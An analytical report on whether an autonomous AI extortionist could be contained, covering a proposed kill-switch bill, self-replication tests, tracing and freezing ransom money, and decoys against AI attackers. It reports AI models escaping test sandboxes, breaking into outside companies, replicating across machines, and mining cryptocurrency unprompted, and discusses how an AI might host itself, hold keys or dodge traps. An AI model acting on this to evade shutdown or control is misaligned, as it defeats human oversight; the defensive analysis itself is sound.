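Whether an AI extortionist could continue on a different model would depend on where its goals came from. Attack agents keep much of their information in ordinary files. GTG-10007 saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, and another model could read them. If the goal of extorting people came from the instructions, it could carry over to the new model. If it came from the original model's training, a different company's model would probably not share it and might refuse to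 help.

### An AI hosted by its own developer

An AI could also misbehave while its developer was running it, with no customer involved. The developer could then stop the model directly, so the hard part would be noticing the problem and deciding to act.

AI companies can be slow to notice that a model needs to be stopped, as two cases from 2026 show, though neither involved extortion. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article in favor of regulation from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes both. During a test, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment, broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and were loose on the internet for four days. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into three outside companies since April, after a supplier wrongly gave them internet access. Both developers could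 have stopped their models at any time but did not know they needed to.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to the Lieu office's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu argues that the government has no procedure for anything between doing nothing and a complete shutdown, and that an emergency is the wrong time to invent one.

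The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developing the model must have required more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Department of Homeland Security could revise these definitions.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. They would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. After such an incident, DHS could order a proportionate response, and a company could appeal but would have to comply in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

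Under the bill, a serious incident occurs when a model interferes with a lawful shutdown, hides its actions from monitoring, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. An extortion campaign by an autonomous AI would probably qualify from the start because the AI would be pursuing an unintended goal.

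GTG-2002 probably would not have qualified under the bill, because a person wanted the extortion. Its ransoms were also too small to reach the damage threshold on their own, since $500,000 from each of the 17 organisations would have totalled $8.5 million. In cases involving ordinary criminals, the bill would mainly require companies to be able to do what Anthropic already does.

An order would be slow compared with a three-hour attack, although a company could act before receiving one. An order would also not affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, or hijacked servers running those copies.

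The bill might not cover a repeat of the OpenAI case, because it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". But it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's models had left theirs, so DHS might decide that the exclusion no longer applied.

Rep. Ted Lieu seems to want the bill to cover such cases. In his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (6 August 2026), he cites unauthorised hacks by companies' models as the reason for urgency. Congress had not passed the bill by then.

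## Where could an autonomous AI run, and who could switch it off?

An AI can act only while a computer is running it. If the authorities could find and switch off every machine running an AI extortionist, they would stop it more completely than a warrant stops a person who can hide and wait. How hard it would be to find every machine depends largely on the size of the AI, because size determines which machines can run it.

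### How large are the models?

To move to a new machine, a language model has to copy or download its weights, the numbers it learned in training and uses to produce every answer. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes. If a ransomware program takes up 5 megabytes, the model is about 24,000 times larger. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, the ransomware would arrive in less than half a second and the model in a little over two and a half hours.

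More capable models are larger still. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some of the leading companies' models may have more than 5 trillion weights. Models of that size have to run in data centres.

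The machine also needs enough fast memory to hold the weights while it runs the model. Air and colleagues ran the 119-gigabyte model on two Nvidia H100 chips, which together rent for $5–8 an hour. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, needed one older chip at $1–2 an hour and should also fit on a top gaming card. If the first highly autonomous attackers need around 100 H100s, which is within the range the HACCA researchers guessed, renting them at these prices would cost $6,000 to $9,600 a day.

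Weaker hardware can run an AI model, but slowly. Anthropic's researchers split Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion weights, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 fragments of text per second, so an answer of 2,000 fragments would take about 85 minutes.

### Four kinds of host

An autonomous AI could rent machines from a large cloud company or through a smaller, decentralised marketplace, which connects customers with many independent owners of machines. It could also run on a customer's stolen cloud account or on its own hardware, and it might spread across infected home computers, as a botnet does. The table gives rough judgements based on how these services usually work.

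| Host | Who could notice | Who could cut it off | Checks that apply | How quickly the AI could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company | The company, through billing, traffic and complaints | The company, by itself or under a court order | Payment details, and often a review before a new customer gets many high-end chips | Minutes on the same account, but probably days for a new account with as many chips |
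| Smaller or decentralised marketplace | The marketplace or the machine's owner | Either of them, if they respond to complaints | They vary widely | Perhaps hours, if similar machines are free |
| Stolen cloud account | The customer, often through the bill, or the cloud company | Either of them | Only those the real customer has already passed | As soon as it has another stolen login |
| Its own hardware | The building's operator, the internet provider, or police who trace the purchase | Police with a warrant, or whoever supplies power and internet access | The seller's checks, and export controls on some chips | Probably weeks |

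A stolen account is quick to replace but may not last long, because AI chips are expensive and the customer may notice the bill. Two H100s would add $120–192 a day, which a large company might overlook for weeks, but few customers would overlook the charge for 100. A small model, which needs fewer chips, could therefore stay unnoticed for longer than a large one.

An AI running on its own hardware would avoid account checks, but somebody would have to take delivery of the machines and plug them in. That person could be arrested, frightened or offered a reward, so the tactics that work on human criminals would apply again.

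Banks must run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on people who open accounts. American cloud companies have had no such general duty. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required them and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers, and to report foreign customers who trained powerful AI models. A year later the department had not finalized the rule, and President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. In March 2026 the HACCA researchers were still urging governments to strengthen KYC checks to account for AI agents.

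Even if an AI passed such a check with a stolen identity, investigators could compare the provider's record with other accounts.

### Can current systems obtain computing and copy themselves?

*RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the skills an AI would need to copy itself without help. Its 20 groups of tasks cover four areas: obtaining resources, stealing the model's weights, installing the model on new machines, and staying there.

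The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a 7% success rate per attempt is enough to score about 50%, so a model could score well on a task it usually failed. The agents could rent machines through a cloud company's software, but they never passed an identity check.

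That last result now looks dated. According to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, AISI has found that models increasingly succeed at obtaining computing power and passing identity checks. Air and colleagues report that success in AISI's replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* emphasises that the tests take place in controlled, simplified environments.

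They also test each skill separately. If the results were independent, a system that succeeded 60% of the time in each of the four areas would get through all four in one try about 13% of the time.

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the steps together. They gave an agent one prompt and access to a network containing a second machine, which ran a website with a deliberate security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to get a login, copy a model and its software to the second machine, and start the copy. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The published success rates leave out attempts in which the model refused the task, so the table also gives the rate for all attempts.

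| Model | Success when the model did not refuse | Success in all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models installed the large Qwen model rather than copying themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. Their scores measure how well a capable agent can install an open-weight model, while the Qwen scores come closer to measuring self-replication.

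Copies could also make further copies. In one run the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, and it spread through machines in the US, Finland and India without human intervention in 2 hours 41 minutes, about 54 minutes a step. Each step involved a different flaw. But the researchers had rented the machines and arranged for each copy to find the next machine. If each step succeeds 33% of the time, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time, so one completed chain doesn't show that most chains would succeed.

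A research group led from Toronto built a worm (a program that spreads between computers without human help) controlled by an AI model that runs on a single graphics card. According to the group's website, cleverhans, the worm also infects weaker machines, which send their queries to infected machines with graphics cards. This gives the worm more possible targets, but if defenders removed the machines with graphics cards, the others would lose the model that controls them.

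In *Import AI 467* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the success rate of a full attack by a self-replicating agent at about 37%. He considered this high enough to be concerning but low enough that the test would still be useful for future open-weight models.

### Anthropic's test of household devices

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman predicted in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be able to spread across cheap household devices within months. In one of their tests, a model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. In another, they placed an agent on one of eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices and told it to spread to the rest.

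GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate.

Tom's Hardware points out that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too weak for it. It installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device, so it was not replicating itself either. A defender could have stopped the spread by switching off the server.

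Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, he objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password.

Outside experts still take the forecast seriously. Chris Canal of EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have expected to start worrying around summer 2027. Michael Bailey, who studies worms and botnets at Georgia Tech, also expects self-replicating models, but he thinks AI will mainly make familiar attacks cheaper. He expects a real AI botnet to put a small coordinating program on most devices rather than a full copy of the model.

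### What the tests leave out

A population of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody shuts it down. If a copy can make *n* attempts, each with probability *p* of success, *n* × *p* must be greater than 1. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded 6% of the time on the third step of one chain. A copy would need 17 attempts at that rate, or four at 33%. If each attempt takes an hour, 17 attempts would take less than a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder, which would leave ample time.

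Outside a laboratory, *p* would probably be much lower. Each Palisade target had one simple flaw and no defences such as intrusion detection, and the agents knew where to look. The targets also had graphics chips, which few servers on the public internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle, but they didn't test it.

Copying a large model is also conspicuous. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network to swinging a ball and chain in a china shop, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thought the self-replication results would look far less alarming on a network with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, and that their agents moved the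 files in several ways. Their reply is a good one for those companies, but a hospital or a school would have little reason to receive 100 gigabytes of model weights.

The tests also provide little evidence on whether an AI would try to copy itself unprompted, because most of them instructed it to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 agents in realistic working environments without directly instructing them to replicate. More than half tried to do so when they were under pressure to keep a service running and had access to a cluster of machines. An agent may add copies there to do its job, which is different from trying to escape. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

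### Can the authorities police computing?

Some argue that computing is concentrated enough to control. The most capable models need data centres, which have owners, power supplies and addresses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists data centres, networks and electricity among the things an advanced AI needs, and proposes containing one by cutting them off. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* says that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently copy itself because it needs too many resources.

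The opposite view is that copies spread across many providers and countries would survive the authorities' attempts to shut them down. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, told The Guardian that the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Even taking down Emotet, a conventional botnet, required help from many countries.

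Much of the disagreement is about which model the attacker would use. Today, models that can reliably install copies elsewhere are too large for most machines, and models that fit on most machines make too many mistakes. An AI extortionist would therefore either be fairly easy to find or make frequent errors. Small models are improving quickly, so any given level of skill will become possible on more machines, which weakens this protection. But defenders will have better models too, and a small model that matches today's best in a year may face organisations using stronger ones.

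TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a trade-off between spreading quickly and staying hidden, because new infections produce transfers of several gigabytes and unusual traffic between devices. Anthropic expects the number of infected devices to double every few days. A worm that started on one device and doubled every three days would take about 60 days to reach a million. That is much slower than a conventional worm that a human gang could launch, and it would give defenders weeks in which a fairly small cleanup might still work, if somebody noticed.

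AI companies are preparing for copies of an AI to be spread over several of their own machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that they are combining tools that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources the agents use. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such tools could work quickly inside one company, but they wouldn't reach a copy on someone else's server.

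### RAND's rogue-AI exercise

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise on what a government might do if copies of an AI had already spread. Participants played senior US national security officials and had to recommend how the president should respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

Participants wanted different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and some of those responses were incompatible, so they gave high priority to finding out quickly who was responsible. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if an AI was responsible, because the agents had already spread so widely. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could better withstand an attack, and a detailed plan prepared beforehand.

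The participants were pessimistic because the scenario assumed the AI had spread widely, so their view is little evidence of how likely such a spread is. But attribution would probably be a problem even in a much smaller extortion campaign. Investigators who found a ransom note would at first assume that a human gang had written it, and they might spend weeks looking for a person to charge or sanction while the AI moved to new machines.

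### Why nobody would shut down the internet over a ransom

Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, examined three drastic ways to stop a rogue AI worldwide: shutting down the internet, detonating a nuclear weapon at high altitude so that its electromagnetic pulse damages electronics, and releasing a specialised AI to fight the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none was reliable, and all carried large uncertainties and risked catastrophic side effects.

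Governments could try to shut down the internet by interfering with the gateway protocols that let separate networks exchange traffic. But the internet has so many cables and so much built-in redundancy that shutting it down completely may be practically impossible, according to 112.ua's account of Vermeer's work. Another option, exploding a nuclear weapon at high altitude, could provoke nuclear retaliation. Its main precedent is a 1962 test in which the US exploded a hydrogen bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific.

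An extortion campaign wouldn't justify any of these measures. Even a short shutdown of a large part of the internet would probably cost far more than victims pay in ransoms in a year. An AI that kept its demands modest would be safe from them for the same reason human gangs are.

Gruetzemacher proposes a scale of responses to a rogue AI. The mildest level includes closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and using other AI systems against the rogue one. The next includes dividing up networks and denying access to computing, and the most severe includes shutting off power. He designed the scale for catastrophes, so an extortion campaign would call for the mildest measures at most. He also warns that an AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart once the authorities relaxed. Emotet returned in a similar way, through TrickBot.

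Less drastic measures already exist for infected household devices. Anthropic suggests that internet providers warn customers whose devices are infected and limit them to a short list of safe websites. Providers did this during the outbreak of Mirai, a botnet of cameras and routers that disrupted much of the internet in 2016. Britain has since banned easily guessed default passwords on such devices. A provider can cut off an infected device without first working out whether a person or an AI controls it.

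## Could an autonomous AI's money be traced, frozen or seized?

An AI that rents machines has to pay for them, so seizing its money could stop it even if nobody had found the machines. Whether police could seize the money depends on where the AI keeps it and who handles it between the victim's payment and the AI's next rent payment.

### Where someone can stop a ransom

Most ransoms are paid in bitcoin. Every bitcoin transfer appears on a public ledger, which records the amount and the addresses but not the owners' names. Anyone can follow a ransom from one address to the next, but spending it requires the private key, a long secret number, for the address that holds it. No company can cancel a payment or replace a lost key.

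Some companies can freeze cryptocurrency. An exchange that turns bitcoin into ordinary currency usually holds its customers' coins, so it can freeze an account, as one exchange did in 2024 with money from a BlackSuit ransom. The issuer of a stablecoin, a token pegged to a currency such as the dollar, can block an address from moving that stablecoin.

### How the FBI took back part of the Colonial Pipeline ransom

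The best-known seizure by private key followed DarkSide's attack on Colonial Pipeline. Colonial told the FBI about the attack and paid about 75 bitcoins on 8 May 2021. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency*, investigators used the public ledger to follow the money through several transfers and found that 63.7 bitcoins had reached a single address. The FBI had the private key for that address, and a federal judge in California authorised a warrant to seize the coins.

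The FBI recovered 85% of the bitcoins, but they were worth only a little over half of the ransom's original value of $4.4 million because the price of bitcoin had fallen by nearly 40% in a month. Gizmodo's *DOJ Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency From Hackers After Colonial Pipeline Cyberattack* gives the $4.4 million figure. The remaining 11 or so bitcoins presumably went to DarkSide's core group as its cut.

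The Justice Department did not say how the FBI got the key. If agents found it on a server, the same method could work against any attacker, human or AI, that keeps keys on a rented machine. If an informant handed it over, an AI working alone would have no associate who could do the same.

The Justice Department also thanked Colonial for reporting the attack quickly. A victim usually learns the payment address before anyone else outside the gang, so an early report lets investigators watch the address from the moment the money arrives. Early reporting would be just as useful if an AI had sent the demand.

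### An owner who wants no house or car

A human extortionist who wants a house or a car usually has to change his bitcoin into ordinary currency, and exchange records helped identify criminals such as Zolotarjovs and Volkov. An AI might never need an exchange.

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that cryptocurrency makes harmful AI agents harder to identify and stop. They say authorities can sometimes exert control when cryptocurrency is converted into ordinary money, goods or other cryptocurrency, but that the spread of stablecoins may reduce the need for exchanges. They support their argument with a few incidents and don't measure how often agents escape such controls.

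Some suppliers of computing already accept cryptocurrency, so an AI could pay them without holding dollars. One is Akash, a marketplace for rented processors. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), an article on Akash's own site, lists an Nvidia H100 chip there at $2.73 an hour.

But investigators could then trace the ransom through the supplier. The supplier has to pay its electricity bills in ordinary currency, so the money would probably still reach an exchange, but in the supplier's name. Investigators who followed it that far could ask which machine it had paid for. The answer could lead them directly to the computer the AI was running on, much as prosecutors say Jubair's gift cards led to his apartment complex.

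An AI would also find it harder to keep its private key away from police. A person can write a key on paper and leave it in a drawer for years. An AI that pays its own bills has to keep the key, or some way of using it, on a working computer. If police seized that computer, or got a court order requiring the hosting company to copy its disk, they could take the AI's savings too.

For human gangs these are often separate. BlackSuit, for example, lost its servers but little of its ransom money.

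An AI could split control of its money among several machines so that police could not take it by seizing just one, but every payment would then require several machines to be working at once. If each copy of the AI instead held the whole key, the remaining copies could empty the wallet as soon as one went offline. Police would have to move the money very quickly after a seizure, or copy the key without the AI noticing.

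### How long would one ransom last?

The price of computing gives a rough idea of how often an AI would need a ransom:

months funded = ransom ÷ (processors × hourly price × 730)

Eight H100 processors at $2.50 an hour each cost about $14,600 a month. Together they have 640 gigabytes of memory, which is plenty for the model that Palisade's agents copied between machines but too little for the full GLM-5.2.

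Current prices are mostly higher than $2.50. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a transaction index of $2.74 for mid-October 2026 and a median advertised price of $3.53. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median advertised price of $3.92 for early November. The gap between transaction and advertised prices suggests that many customers pay less than the advertised rate.

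The size of the ransom is even less certain. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports a median payment of $400,000 in the third quarter of 2026, up from $150,000 in the previous quarter. SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026) reports a median of $769,000 from Sophos's survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders. The table shows how many months each ransom would pay for eight H100s.

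| Hourly price per processor | Monthly cost | $150,000 ransom | $400,000 ransom | $769,000 ransom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 (example) | $14,600 | 10 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| $2.74 (transactions) | $16,002 | 9 months | 25 months | 48 months |
| $3.92 (advertised median) | $22,893 | 7 months | 17 months | 34 months |

At the latest median ransom and the higher price, an AI with eight processors would need one paying victim about every 17 months. Coveware says nearly 80% of its incidents end without a payment, so the AI might have to attack about five organisations for each payment. That comes to three or four attacks a year, which investigators might not recognise as a single campaign.

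A larger system would have to extort victims far more often. The HACCA researchers' first attacker might need 100 H100s, which would cost about $286,000 a month at $3.92 an hour, so a $400,000 ransom would cover six weeks. The AI would need eight or nine victims to pay each year, which would mean attacking more than 40.

The AI's payments matter as well as the ransoms, because it would pay for computing much more often than it received money. If it paid by the hour, a single $400,000 ransom would cover nearly 13,000 payments. Paying monthly would cut that to 17, but each supplier would still know which machines the money was for.

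Slow spending also leaves money exposed to seizure for longer. After six months, the eight-processor AI would still have about two-thirds of its $400,000, and anyone who got its private key could take that. The 100-processor AI would have spent each ransom within weeks, so police would find little left to seize from old ones. But it would run out of money for computing soon after its income stopped.

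Seizing only some of the money could lead to more attacks. If police recovered half of its ransoms, the large AI would need twice as many paying victims to keep all its processors. A human gang could accept lower profits or retire. The AI could also run on fewer processors, but it might be unwilling to if it valued its computing highly.

This assumes the AI pays for computing. One that ran entirely on stolen accounts or other people's unprotected servers would have no computing bill, and seizing its money would do little to stop it. It would also have less reason to extort anyone, although it might still need money to buy stolen passwords or pay human helpers.

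Even with money, an autonomous AI might not be able to get computing power. In Sarı's snapshot of provider listings, only 30% of H100 offers were confirmed as available, though many of the others gave no stock information.

### Why a stablecoin is easier to freeze than bitcoin

An AI with regular bills in dollars would have a good reason to hold stablecoins. If the price of bitcoin fell as far as it did in the month after the Colonial payment, a $400,000 bitcoin reserve meant to cover 17 months of bills would cover less than 11.

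Stablecoins avoid that problem but put the money under a company's control. They run on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that record who owns what. Marino and Juels explain that some of these contracts let the issuer put an address on a deny list, and sometimes confiscate what it holds. The issuer doesn't need the owner's private key, or even to know whether the owner is a person.

Freezing an AI's money requires much less information than other ways of taking it, because police need only the right address and an issuer willing to act. They don't have to find the AI's machines or arrest anyone.

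Freezing the money is difficult mainly because software can move it within seconds of receiving it, whereas an issuer normally has to receive a request and decide whether it is justified. Marino and Juels note that stablecoins are still popular with money launderers, which suggests the controls have limits. An AI could also convert its stablecoins to bitcoin and convert back whenever it needed to pay a bill, but every conversion would cost money and leave a record.

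Freezing a ransom immediately could also harm the victim, because an extortionist who can't use the money has no reason to hand over a decryption key. Investigators might do better to let the victim recover its files first, but by then the AI could have moved the money.

### Payment systems built for AI agents

Several companies now make it easier for AI agents to pay for things. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, offers tools that give an agent its own wallet. It also introduced x402, an open standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins. The website replies to a request with a price, the agent sends a signed payment, and the website provides the service, which can be computing, including the computing the agent itself runs on. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers ordinary payment networks as well as stablecoins and other cryptocurrency.

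Identity checks at American banks provide only for a person or a legal entity such as a company, and an AI is neither. To use a bank, it would need somebody else's account, or a company set up by a person who could pass the checks. Exchanges and wallet services that hold customers' keys generally have to run know-your-customer checks too.

An AI can avoid these checks by creating its own wallet, because software can generate a private key without anyone's permission. x402 requires only that the wallet contain enough stablecoins to pay. A seller can still check its buyers' identities, but the payment doesn't prove who they are.

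The risk of freezing makes agent payments less useful to an extortionist. x402 does not require a passport, but it normally uses a currency whose issuer can freeze the wallet. Bitcoin is harder to freeze but less convenient for paying small bills automatically. An AI that used the agent payment systems could therefore buy computing easily, but it would have to keep some of its money where a company could block it.

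Sellers are also at risk if a customer pays them with ransom money. A seller that found out could end the service at once, and might have to.

### Agents that lost their own money

Agents that control money have already made expensive mistakes. Marino and Juels describe one called Lobstar Wilde, which meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. That is more than the latest median ransom and enough to rent eight H100s for about 20 months. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending him about $100,000 in cryptocurrency.

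Nobody can normally reverse such transfers. Marino and Juels treat this as a danger to the public, because victims of a harmful agent can't get their money back. It is also a danger to an AI extortionist, since a hidden instruction in a message might be enough to make it send away its savings.

Blockchains sometimes undo transactions. Ethereum, the network on which many stablecoins run, has done so at least once, but only because its users agreed to it. They would be very unlikely to agree again over a ransom of a few hundred thousand dollars.

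Agents may also obtain money in ways nobody intended. Alibaba researchers found that one of their agents had opened hidden network connections and begun mining cryptocurrency without being told to. This was not extortion, but it shows that an agent can start acquiring resources without a criminal operator.

### Paying partners without trust

BlackCat could keep Notchy's share of the ransom because the payment went to BlackCat first. A smart contract could prevent this by holding the money and paying it out automatically once certain conditions were met. Marino and Juels worry that an AI could use such contracts to attract suppliers of passwords or computing power who would not otherwise trust it. A contract that still held money could keep paying people even after the AI had been shut down.

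The contract would need a way to check the conditions by itself. It can easily confirm that a payment has arrived, so it could divide a ransom between two partners. It is harder to check whether a stolen password still works or whether somebody has secretly kept a copy of a victim's data, so a deal that depends on either would still require trusting somebody.

Criminals already use smart contracts for other purposes. Help Net Security reports that DeadLock, a ransomware group, hosts its leak site on Polygon blockchain smart contracts. The site is harder to seize than one on an ordinary server because nobody can easily delete a contract. The contract's transactions also stay on the blockchain, so investigators can use them as evidence years later.

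### Would checks designed for agents help?

Marino and Juels propose several controls aimed specifically at AI agents:

- Developers would test, before release, whether a model can use cryptocurrency and whether it tends to cause harm with it, even if they don't plan to give it a wallet.
- Wallets made for agents would have spending limits, or would require a person or a more trusted agent to approve payments.
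- Developers would build kill switches into the contracts that agents create, and make some agent transactions reversible.
- Exchanges and wallet companies would watch for transactions that look like the work of an agent.
- Platforms that can already freeze funds would ask for proof of human approval, such as a face scan, when a transaction looked unusual.

Spending limits and approval rules would help honest developers whose agents make mistakes. Lobstar Wilde's tip would probably not have gone through if a person had needed to approve it. But an AI extortionist would not choose a wallet with such controls, and Marino and Juels accept that agents may learn to use cryptocurrency without being given tools for it.

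Monitoring could cover an AI that had made its own wallet, but looking for agent-like behaviour would produce many false alarms. Suppose a million agents have wallets and ten of those agents are extortionists. A detector that catches 99% of the extortionists and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 10,000 false alarms and about ten correct ones. As more companies give wallets to their agents, behaving like an agent will become even weaker evidence of crime.

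Investigators who start from a victim's payment don't have this problem, because they already know that the money is a ransom. They can trace it in much the same way whether its owner is a person or an AI, though the difference could matter later, when they decide whether to look for a suspect or a machine.

Requiring human approval would have more effect if the stablecoin issuer imposed it, because an AI can't avoid the issuer's rules by creating its own wallet. But applying the requirement widely would defeat much of the purpose of agent payments, so Marino and Juels suggest it only for transactions that seem anomalous. A rent payment of the same size every month might never seem anomalous. Marino and Juels also warn that agents could deceive people into approving payments without proper thought. An AI with money could also pay someone to approve them.

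## Can decoy systems trap an AI attacker?

Police can freeze a ransom only after a victim has paid it, but defenders can set traps inside their own networks before then. An AI that relies on what it reads there might be easier to trap than a person. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 partly support this. AI agents spent much of their effort on decoys, and many were exposed by them. But newer models seem harder to fool, and decoys protect a network best when something responds to the alarms they raise.

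### Three kinds of trap

A honeypot is a decoy system that nobody has a legitimate reason to connect to, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. A planted credential is a fake password or key left where a thief would look for one. It opens nothing of value, but trying to use it raises an alarm. Planted text is writing that the defender expects a language model to read, such as an instruction to stop the attack or a request for the model's name.

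Traps can detect an intruder, delay it on worthless machines, let researchers study its methods, or disrupt the attack. A trap may do one of these things well and another badly. For example, a decoy that an attacker recognises after a minute has failed to delay the attack, but it has already raised the alarm.

### Decoys that delay and decoys that stop

In *Perry*, Singer, Saquib and colleagues (2025) tested decoys against an AI attacker in an emulated network. Their program asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, for commands, ran them and returned the results. They made ten runs without decoys and ten against each of three decoy defences. With decoys present, 88–92% of the model's commands went to decoy machines. The model stole data in two of the ten runs without decoys and in none of the 30 runs with them.

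The theft figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the model usually failed even without decoys. If decoys made no difference, there would still be about a 6% chance (45/780) that both successes fell among the ten undefended runs. The share of wasted commands is stronger evidence, and it suggests a long delay. An agent that spends 90% of its commands on decoys needs ten commands for each one that reaches a real machine, so an intrusion that normally takes three hours would take about 30, unless the attacker ran several agents in parallel.

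The researchers also tested whether decoys can stop an attack, using scripted attackers with fixed strategies. Passive decoys slowed these attackers but usually didn't keep them from their goals. Defences that reacted to the attackers stopped many of them. The simplest reset any machine that contacted a decoy to a clean copy, which removed the attacker.

In a network modelled on that of Equifax, an American credit bureau, a script imitating the DarkSide ransomware group achieved 99% of its goals against decoys alone. It achieved none once the defence monitored each machine closely enough to notice when a decoy was used. In a network modelled on Colonial Pipeline's, it still achieved 40%.

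An attacker who already knows the network can avoid decoys. One set of decoys slowed one script by 49%, but slowed another, which knew the layout, by about 2.5%. The second script touched the decoys only after it had stolen everything it targeted.

The researchers took one of their test networks, in which each machine holds the login for another, from earlier studies that included Mirage, a 2024 project on deception against autonomous attacks. Claude's results are more relevant to an AI extortionist than results from those attacks, because a language model chose each step.

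### Instructions hidden for a language model

The first traps designed for language-model agents relied on planted instructions. In late 2024 Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov put a honeypot on the public internet with text meant to make an AI agent reveal itself, and also analysed the timing of the agent's replies. Around the same time, Dario Pasquini and two colleagues described Mantis, a set of decoy services whose hidden instructions derail an attacking agent. One mode leads the agent to compromise the attacker's own machine, which amounts to hacking back.

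*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions. Pasquini and Reworr now favour traps that instead ask for information in return for something the agent wants. One decoy server appears to hold keys for installing software on electrical substations. To get them, the agent has to name its model and write a short explanation with each request.

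The researchers then compare the wording with samples from known models. Across 15 candidate models, the names and the wording together identified the right one about 90% of the time. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the wording still helped identify them. But the wording test can only choose among models it has samples from, so it would give an attacker using an unfamiliar model the wrong label or none.

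If the extortionist uses a hosted model, knowing which model it is would help the defender, who could ask the provider to look for the extortionist's account. It would help less with an open-weight model.

### Tests on newer models

Fixed decoys have less effect on recent models. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried 13 fixed traps on six models. On average, the traps affected fewer than a fifth of an agent's steps over a 20-step stretch. The researchers argue that capable agents notice inconsistencies as they explore and return to the real target.

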